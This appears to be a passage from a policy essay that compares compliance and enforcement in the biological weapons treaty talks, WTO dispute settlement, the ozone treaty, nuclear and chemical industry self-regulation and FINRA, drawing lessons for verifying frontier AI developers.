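On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that more changes to the text would not help. He argued that the protocol would neither improve verification nor deter cheating, because too many innocent laboratories could do the same work as a weapons laboratory. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States also feared that it would weaken controls on exporting dangerous materials and equipment. The talks needed consensus, so they collapsed.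 That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

American drug and biotechnology firms had campaigned against parts of the protocol for years. A visitor might learn a valuable production method by seeing which equipment a firm used, and even a groundless suspicion of making germ weapons could ruin a company's reputation. Their main trade association would accept investigations of specific accusations but opposed random visits. The firms helped weaken the protocol, but they may not have caused its failure, since the United States rejected it even after negotiators had softened the visits to meet such objections.

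The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several hidden American biodefence projects, including one that had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered this work legal because its purpose was defensive. A foreign inspector might have judged it a breach, so the United States had reason to fear being wrongly accused as well as losing secrets.

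The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. In December 2022 its members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification on the agenda. The group works by consensus and must finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details.

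### Why the chemical and biological treaties came out differently

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss either treaty, but their theory fits the contrast fairly well. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs tonnes, and its production leaves traces that inspectors can test for. A laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of bacteria from a small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors would therefore need more access, often to places full of commercial and biodefence secrets, and could still prove less. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technologies with both civilian and military uses are most difficult to verify when the two uses look alike and the technology is common throughout the economy.

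Part of the American objection was that inspection could not catch cheats, which would make it useless even in a country with no secrets to protect. In the model, such inspection fails to reach the necessary p, whereas the trade-off concerns what a state gives up to reach it. Mahley made both arguments, and his government had reason to emphasise whichever sounded better. But the two are related, because inspectors could have caught more cheats with more access, which the United States was unwilling to give.

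Politics is the main rival explanation. Governments finished the chemical treaty in 1992, just after the Cold War, when cooperation was unusually easy. The biological draft reached a new American administration that distrusted treaties and also abandoned agreements on climate and missile defence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that rivals must be seriously open to a deal before the design of verification matters. Vaynman's own later book gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

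The change of administration probably explains why the rejection was so blunt, but American officials had already resisted strong visits throughout the 1990s, under a president who supported a protocol in principle.

Chemical companies were more willing to accept inspection than drug companies, although both had trade secrets. The chemical companies helped to design the inspection rules over many years and then lobbied for the treaty. One reason was that the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so they would have lost customers if the United States had refused to join. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed, and the ban on biological weapons would remain in force either way, so rejecting inspection seemed to carry little risk.

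The trade-off seems to explain why biological inspection was harder to design, and the difference in outside options seems to explain why firms fought it. The reluctance persisted under both treaties. When Congress wrote the chemical treaty into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, a right the treaty does not give.

### What an inspector without penalties can offer

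The two-developer game can include this reluctance. Let s be what a developer loses when inspectors see its secrets. If their reports lead to no penalty at all, both developers still race, and each ends up with 1 − s, which is worse than having no agreement. Inspection becomes worth accepting only if somebody acts on the reports, such as a government, a customer or the other developer. But then a mistaken report can bring a penalty on an innocent developer, even if the inspectors themselves cannot impose one. Joining now requires

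3 − qF − s ≥ the outside option

At F = 5 and q = 0.1, the laggard, whose outside option is 1, can tolerate losing secrets worth up to 1.5, while the leader, whose outside option is 2.5, cannot tolerate losing any. Removing the inspectors' power to punish does not help the leader if others will punish based on the inspectors' findings.

The thousands of routine chemical inspections show that s can be small enough when inspectors know exactly what they are looking for and can leave everything else covered. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle. An AI developer might likewise let an auditor run agreed tests on a model without handing over the model or its training method. That would protect the developer's secrets, but the auditor could not tell whether the company had another, undeclared model.

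## Punishment left to the members: world trade rules and the ozone treaty

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors establish facts and leave others to decide how to respond. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, has judges who decide whether a member has broken the trade rules and how heavily the injured country may retaliate, but only that country can carry out the retaliation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also left punishment to its members, but it directed their main penalty at countries that refused to join.

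### How the WTO punishes

A country that believes another has broken world trade rules begins by asking for talks. If these fail, a panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears the complaint. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. It had seven members, three of whom heard each case. A country that lost got a reasonable period to change its law. If it did not, the winner could ask to "suspend concessions", which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators settled any argument about the amount.

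Before 1995 the losing country in a trade dispute could block the ruling. The United States, tired of others blocking rulings in its favour, pressed for a new system in which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Governments gave up the kind of veto over trade that the Soviet Union had insisted on keeping over atomic energy. They risked tariffs at worst, a smaller danger than the war Stalin might have risked. But appointments to the Appellate Body still required consensus, so any member could block one.

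The penalty also may not exceed the trade that the injured country loses, and it covers only losses after the deadline for compliance. A country can therefore break a rule for several years without penalty, and one that gains more from the breach than its victim loses has no financial reason to stop. These limits suit leaders who, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested, want room to cheat occasionally.

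### What $21 million a year was worth to Antigua

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people, licensed internet betting firms to reduce its dependence on tourism. Most of their customers were American, and American federal law prohibited the business. Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its gambling market to foreign firms. It accepted that the bans were necessary to protect public morals. But another American law seemed to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that foreign firms could do the same.

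The United States missed its deadline of April 2006, and Antigua asked to impose trade retaliation worth $3.443 billion a year. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts American trade policy, replied that Antigua's loss was at most $500,000. USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) noted that the claim was nearly four times Antigua's annual output.

Much of the gap came from different assumptions about how the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened the whole market to remote gambling, while the Americans assumed that it would have opened only betting on horse races. The arbitrators adopted the American assumption (WTO, *United States*, 2007). One arbitrator dissented and thought Antigua's assumption reasonable, because the Appellate Body had found the bans as a whole unjustified and the United States had already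 had its chance to choose another remedy.

The arbitrators trusted neither side's calculations and described themselves as "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". They made two estimates of their own, one from a consultancy's figures for betting revenue and one from the number of jobs lost in Antigua's betting industry.

| Antigua's annual loss, in millions of dollars | From revenue figures | From jobs lost |
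|---|---|---|
| Fall in revenue from American customers since 2001 | 304 | 196 |
| After removing business lost to competitors in the region | 164 | 128 |
| Horse racing only, at 11% of the total | 18 | 14 |
| After allowing for growth in American demand | 23 | 18 |

The last two figures average $20.5 million, which the arbitrators rounded up to $21 million. Restricting the calculation to horse racing removed 89% of the loss. Without that restriction, the average would have been $146 million before any growth in demand, although the dissenting arbitrator noted that a fully open market would also have brought in new American competitors.

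Antigua bought nearly half its imports from the United States, so using its award to impose tariffs would mostly have raised prices for Antiguans. Even ending all trade between the two countries would have cut American exports by less than 0.02%. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its obligations to protect American intellectual property, such as copyrights, up to a value of $21 million a year, or about seven cents per American. IELP Blog's *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007) remarked that the United States "must be pretty happy with that amount".

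The United States withdrew its promise on gambling rather than open its market, and agreed compensation with larger trading partners, including the European Union. Antigua received final authorisation in 2013 but appears never to have used it. A business selling unlicensed American films would have needed customers and might have deterred the investors and tourists the country depends on. The United States told the WTO in December 2023 that it was willing to seek a settlement if the effort was genuine, Antigua News (2023) reported. Antigua's government has since said that a settlement may take "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

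Brazil did better against the United States. It won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2009 arbitrators let it impose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in trade retaliation, partly by suspending protection for American intellectual property. The United States paid Brazil's cotton industry about $147 million a year so that Brazil would not retaliate, then settled the case in 2014 for another $300 million. Brazil used the same legal procedure, but it had a market that American firms did not want to lose.

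### How the United States closed the appeals court

The United States refused to reappoint an Appellate Body member in 2016 because it objected to rulings he had taken part in, and in 2017 it began blocking all appointments. Two terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, but an appeal needs three (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). President Biden's administration did not reverse the policy (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*).

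A country that loses before a WTO panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, calls this appealing "into the void" and reports that most panel rulings have ended this way. The United States disabled the Appellate Body and so gave every losing country the veto that governments had abolished in 1995.

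In its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) complained that the Appellate Body had missed its 90-day limit for deciding appeals and that its members had gone on hearing cases after their terms expired. More seriously, USTR accused it of treating its own rulings as precedents and of creating obligations that governments had never accepted. Robert Lighthizer, then the trade representative, complained in the report that some of the Appellate Body's interpretations had prevented the United States from counteracting China's economic practices.

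One long dispute concerned duties on "dumped" goods, which a firm sells abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm exports two identical machines, one for $10 less than its home price and one for $10 more. On average it is not dumping. American officials counted the price difference on the second machine as zero, which produced an average dumping margin of $5 and justified a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method, called zeroing. The Americans insisted that negotiators had never agreed to ban it.

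Defenders of the Appellate Body blamed its small budget and vague treaties, according to Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. Judges who apply a vague text will always seem to someone to be inventing rules. IELP Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) was harsher, calling the criticisms a cover for protectionism and noting that the United States had lost far more cases than any other country. That count is less damning than it sounds, because the United States has also faced the most complaints and complainants usually win.

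The Americans were right that the Appellate Body had broken its deadline, but that could have been fixed. In late 2019 other members offered to restate the limits on its powers, including the deadline and the rule against binding precedents. The United States refused, saying that members must first work out why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing limits. A country that mainly feared wrongful rulings would have had reason to accept the offer, or at least to negotiate, because it was meant to make such rulings rarer. But the Americans could reply that judges who had ignored the limits before might ignore them again.

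### The substitute court and the position in 2026

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and other World Trade Organization members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants promise not to block rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. They appeal instead to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, who are supposed to decide within 90 days, and the usual WTO rules on retaliation apply to the decision. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

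The arrangement had produced only two awards by the middle of 2025, although the promise to accept an appeal may have led some countries to settle. It cannot help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined. The European Union, the arrangement's leading supporter, acknowledged in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) that the WTO as a whole had not guaranteed binding rulings with a right of appeal since December 2019.

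In February 2026 the United States itself appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body after losing a case about tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. The body's seven seats are empty, so it cannot hear the appeal. In April the United States blocked a proposal by 130 WTO members to fill them, for the 96th time according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026). In November it objected when Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, and the WTO did not set one up, according to McLoone (2026) in *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*. Under WTO rules a country can block the first request for a panel but not the second.

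### Whether the court became too effective

The American campaign could mean that states tolerate a non-sovereign court only while it is weak. The United States tolerated the gambling ruling, which cost it almost nothing. It fought hardest over rulings that changed its behaviour, such as those on zeroing. In December 2003, President George W. Bush withdrew steel tariffs within weeks of a final ruling, with the European Union ready to retaliate against some $2.2 billion of American goods.

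Jennifer Hillman, a former American member of the Appellate Body, came close to this view when she told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the perceived strength of dispute settlement had contributed to a lack of balance in the WTO. Members had filed nearly 600 disputes but found it very hard to agree on new rules. A national legislature can usually change a law if it dislikes how the courts interpret it. On this account, the strength of dispute settlement did harm mainly because WTO members needed consensus to change a rule, which made an unpopular interpretation nearly permanent.

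But an effective court also benefited the United States. In October 2019, two months before appeals stopped, the WTO allowed it to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus, the largest award in the WTO's history. The European Union still wanted the Appellate Body back despite these tariffs, and so did China, which had lost many cases. Losing cases was therefore not enough to turn a member against the court.

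The outside option explains part of the difference. The United States imports so much that it can pressure most countries by threatening tariffs, whether or not a judge permits it. Smaller economies lose more when power decides a dispute. But the European Union is also a huge market, so size cannot be the whole explanation. American politicians were also particularly attached to the anti-dumping duties that the Appellate Body kept restricting.

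The effectiveness of the court and the growth of its powers are hard to tell apart, because nobody complains that a court has exceeded its powers if its rulings can safely be ignored. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about weak courts, which is that a member with a good outside option may turn against a court that restricts a policy it cares about, particularly if no one can overrule the judges. The United States did this without leaving the WTO, by using its veto over appointments to the court. Some lawyers argued that the other members could have filled the seats by a vote, but the members never tried, perhaps because a court rejected by the United States, the largest importer, would have had little power over that country.

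### The ozone treaty's trade ban, fund and committee

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Richer countries stopped making CFCs by the end of 1995 and the rest by 2010, apart from small exemptions.

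The Protocol banned members from trading CFCs, and products that contained them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, the market left to those outside shrank. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* adds that the treaty also gave chemical companies certainty, which made it safer for them to invest in substitutes.

The ban would have hit poor countries hard, and they had done little to cause the problem. The treaty gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. China and India had stayed out of the treaty, but after the members agreed on the fund, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

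A separate committee of ten members deals with countries that join and then fall behind. Another member, the treaty's secretariat or the country itself can report a case to the committee, which usually begins by agreeing a timetable and offering help. The members can also issue a warning or suspend a country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours admitted that they would miss the deadline for CFCs. The members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid to its progress, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. Chayes and Chayes would have recommended the aid and the timetable, while Downs and his co-authors would probably have credited the trade restrictions.

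### Barrett's tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that the trade ban changed the problem that governments faced. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) attributes the Protocol's success to credible sanctions, a good system for compliance and a clear goal. In slides from a later talk, Barrett (2016) calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination". Countries coordinate when each prefers to do what most others do, as with driving on the right, so nobody needs to be punished.

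Ruhr University Bochum (2021), in lecture slides, gives a simple version of his model. There are N countries. Cutting emissions costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. Trade with each partner is worth g. If z other countries have already joined, a newcomer loses trade with the N − 1 − z countries still outside, and a country that stays out loses trade with the z members. Joining is worthwhile when

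g[z − (N − 1 − z)] ≥ c − b

Suppose there are ten countries, c is 3, and b and g are both 1.

| Others already in | Joins, no ban | Stays out, no ban | Joins, with ban | Stays out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Without the ban, a country always gets 2 more by staying out than by joining, even though all ten would get 7 each if everyone joined. With the ban, a country does better staying out if five or fewer others have joined, and better joining if six or more have. Everyone joining and everyone staying out are therefore both stable outcomes. In the laboratory experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, by contrast, a player who stayed out did better as more of the others joined.

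The ban leaves the first countries to join worse off, since a lone member would get −11. The negotiators therefore had the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. A ban can also be too weak to get any country to join. If g were 0.2 in this example, a country would stay out even after all nine others had joined.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, although refusing to trade hurts them too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy when used for climate change. Members of the ozone treaty had a selfish reason to enforce its trade ban, because the ban stopped foreign firms from taking the business their own firms had given up. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying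 Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to the supply of a global public good produces a coordination game "at best", so an agreement may still get stuck with too few members. Using market access to pressure AI firms would involve the same uncertainty.

It is hard to establish how much the ban achieved, because almost every country joined the treaty and members seldom had to apply the ban. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances that depended on CFCs, is often cited as having joined to protect its exports. China and India are better evidence that the fund led countries to join. Since the ban and the fund operated together, the near-universal membership cannot be used to tell which mattered more.

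### Why ozone was easier

The costs and benefits of protecting the ozone layer were unusually favourable. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that the United States would gain dozens of times what it spent on phasing out CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. In the table, b would be larger than c, and such a country would cut without being threatened. The United States, the largest consumer, was therefore not really in a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade ban was mainly needed to bring in countries with less to gain.

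A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the total and publicly backed international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and a treaty would force its competitors to give up CFCs too. A company can support a common rule out of self-interest without capturing the regulator, if that rule also protects the public.

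Most uses of CFCs had substitutes within a few years, and consumers hardly noticed the change. This kept c low, so a ban on a narrow group of products could persuade countries to join. The same ban would have been far too weak if CFCs had mattered as much to the economy as oil.

### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

Russia had admitted that it would miss its deadline, but scientists had to detect a later breach by measuring the air. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that annual emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the upper atmosphere might have accounted for as much as half of the apparent increase, but leaks from old foam and refrigerators did not seem able to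 explain it, so someone was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

The atmospheric scientist Ross Salawitch told the Associated Press (2018) that continued "rogue production" would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer. EFCTC, a European industry body for makers of related chemicals, thought the effect would not be significant if emissions stayed at the same level. But foam releases its gas over decades, so a year's emissions may reflect only part of what factories have made.

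In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 of 21 Chinese foam companies it had contacted admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper. In 2019 a team led by Matt Rigby, one of Montzka's co-authors, traced the pollution using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which recorded unusually high levels when the wind came from eastern China. The team calculated that emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for roughly 40 to 60% of the global increase, and there were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

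China denied that production was on the scale inferred from the measurements, but it inspected factories, destroyed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. The treaty's members asked for better monitoring and reports, but they appear never to have declared China in breach. The ban on trade with non-members did not apply, because China was a member.

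Publicity and diplomatic pressure probably influenced the Chinese government, but the factories were also breaking China's own laws, which the government had the authority to enforce. It could close them once outsiders had shown roughly where to look. The outsiders did not need permission to enter China because the emissions had blown across the sea to Korea and Japan.

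## Industries that police themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and stockbroking

Every company, like the Chinese factories that made CFC-11, answers to a government, but governments sometimes leave much of the policing to the industry itself. In the United States, nuclear plants, chemical companies and stockbrokers each have a self-regulatory organisation. The consequences for a member that ignores its organisation differ greatly between the three industries.

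### Secret grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules would not by itself make a plant safe, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

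*Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, covers INPO's first 15 years. The title describes the companies' position after 1979, when another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them. They also shared some of the financial risk, because since 1975 federal law has made every reactor owner contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Rees adds that the companies had a less noble motive: they wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down.

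The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO, as it worked in about 2010, as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members, including permanent staff, industry employees on loan for up to two years, and visitors from other companies' plants who joined for that inspection alone. The team studied data from the site for two weeks and spent two more at the site watching the staff at work and in simulator exercises. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

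INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO praised the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4.

A bad grade also cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own jointly, charged plants with better grades lower premiums. It required owners to stay active in INPO or prove they had equally good oversight elsewhere, which no owner had ever tried to do. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also had its own full-time inspectors at every plant, and it spent about $800 million a year on reactor safety when INPO's whole budget was $99 million.

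INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when its reports stay secret. Campaigners led by Ralph Nader spent nine years suing for the reports and lost in 1993. In the 1980s a panel of industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, and this was the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected.

Secrecy makes INPO's results hard to judge. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell a great deal in the three decades after Three Mile Island, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so INPO's share of the improvement is unclear. The Deepwater Horizon commission judged INPO favourably but relied heavily on Rees, so the two are not independent sources. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which both INPO and the NRC had missed.

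### Peach Bottom

For more than two years, the pressure of bad grades did not work at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin (1988), then the company's president, forwarded to the NRC a long letter in which Zack Pate, the president of INPO, listed the warnings the company had received.

In December 1984 INPO found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. It inspected again a year later and gave the plant a 5. The managers were so defensive when they heard the results that INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In June 1986 the NRC imposed a $200,000 fine after the plant's operators made a series of errors. That autumn INPO raised the grade to 4.

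In late 1986 the company put six General Electric engineers on the operators' shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behaviour to managers, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, 27 months after INPO's warning, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives INPO more credit, reporting that its concerns prompted the Peach Bottom shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. The claim about grades may describe INPO's later practice, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5. Pate also credited the engineers with alerting the NRC, although he had good reason to claim the shutdown for INPO.

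Even the shutdown did not change the company's senior managers at first. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September 1987. When its inspectors presented their findings from a visit to headquarters, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December INPO read the company's interviews with people who had worked at the plant. At least one of them described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and other times when operators played video games or fought with rubber bands.

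Pate's letter, dated 11 January 1988, went to a committee of the company's board. He called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, blamed senior management for it, and asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The campaign group TMIA (2019) says Austin resigned on 3 February. That summer Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, asked the NRC's commissioners to punish both the company and the individual operators.

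INPO was good at detection and had identified the plant's main weaknesses by the end of 1984. Its penalty was too small to meet the compliance condition, because a few awkward meetings evidently did not trouble these executives much. They lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant and INPO had taken its criticism beyond management. This is a single, notorious case. Other plants may have improved after a private warning, and INPO's secrecy would hide those successes.

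### A chemical code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation was already falling, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies dropped from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that when this happens, the whole industry often suffers if it fails to regulate itself. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or dangerous.

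Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Every member had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper.

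Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but the programme did not require an outside check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. Antitrust law partly explains the reluctance to punish members, because competitors who jointly punish one of their own may be breaking it.

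Supporters expected softer influences to work. Executives would be ashamed to lag behind their peers, companies would absorb new values, and the better ones would teach the rest. Cunningham was more doubtful in *Policing Pollution* (1994) and warned of collective-action problems.

### What members did with their emissions

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cut pollution faster than other American chemical companies. The data came from the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but the members were large and owned about a third of the factories.

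King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a factory of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A factory's score is the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score is the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size. This avoids penalising a company for being big or for making something that is always dirty to produce.

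Companies were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger, better known or more dependent on chemicals. Such companies had the most to gain from the industry's good name. A poor performer could also hide among better ones, because outsiders saw only that all had adopted the same code.

After joining, members improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. Their scores improved by 0.045 less a year than those of comparable non-members, on a scale where 1 is the typical gap between a factory's actual and expected emissions. A second calculation used total emissions from before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2.

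The finding that members did worse is the less secure of the two. Before adjustment, members and non-members improved at almost the same rate. Members look slower only after the calculation allows for their dirtier start, since dirty companies usually find it easier to improve. If members just reported their 1990 emissions more honestly than non-members, they were not dirtier and the adjustment is misplaced. King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving. Membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant, and few companies had switched.

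King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might also have led companies outside it to clean up, by drawing critics' attention to them. Comparing members with non-members would not detect that benefit. The data also do not measure accidents separately, although the codes were partly meant to prevent them. Total emissions in the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period.

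Still, the companies under peer pressure did no better than those free of it, which counts against the view that peer pressure was enough. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributed the programme's success to peer pressure, but these data do not show that the programme succeeded.

### What outside certification changed

When the *Duke Chronicle* reported the findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that the programme had already changed. According to the article, the association had replaced the old codes with a single management system and added compulsory security rules, which outsiders would verify. It later also required independent auditors to certify each member's management system. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since written that a federal report credited his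 and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

Certification makes it harder for a company to adopt the code on paper and ignore it in practice. It also gives the association evidence for expelling a member, which self-assessment seldom would. But an auditor certifying a management system checks that the company sets targets and keeps records, so a company with modest targets can pass. In reply, the spokesman described new procedures but gave no evidence that they had reduced pollution. King and Lenox used data from 1996 and earlier, so their results cannot show whether the reformed programme works.

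### Brokers who must belong

A chemical company could leave its trade association and go on selling chemicals, but US federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit body that its members pay for. The proposed American standards body for frontier AI is modeled on FINRA.

FINRA writes rules for brokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, must approve them. FINRA's staff examine firms and can bring a case before a panel of hearing officers, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which may reduce or cancel the penalty, and finally to a federal court.

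As Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) points out, a firm that loses its FINRA membership can no longer work in the securities industry. Congress removed the outside option, which made expulsion a much heavier threat than it was in the two-developer game. A firm that dislikes FINRA cannot stay in business without joining, but it can go to court.

### Alpine Securities goes to court

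In 2022 a FINRA panel sanctioned Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, for breaking FINRA's rules and ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused the firm of ignoring that order and began a fast-track case to expel it. According to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*, Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA regulates without presidential supervision, that its hearing officers were not properly appointed, and that FINRA could expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision.

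On 22 November 2024 a federal appeals court partly sided with Alpine, ruling that FINRA may not expel the firm until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to request a review has run out (Stradley, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids a private body to exercise government power unless a government agency has the final say. The judges did not have the same concern about fines and suspensions. An expelled firm must close its trading business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot bring that business back (Yale Journal on Regulation).

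The ruling was preliminary. The court found that Alpine would probably win on this point, let the rest of FINRA's case continue, and did not decide whether FINRA had properly appointed its officers. One judge would have stopped the whole proceeding. ThinkAdvisor's *DC Circuit Ruling Deals Blow to FINRA's Disciplinary Authority* (2024) quotes a commentator who thought the decision had put "a giant target on FINRA's back".

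Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further. FINRA replied that the doctrine did not apply to it because it was a private body, and the Justice Department argued that this was the wrong case to decide such questions. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* interpreted the department's argument to mean that the Trump administration was waiting for a better case. The Court declined to hear Alpine's case on 2 June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) concludes that FINRA's structure is intact for now but open to further challenges. FINRA has proposed to delay all its expulsions and similar penalties.

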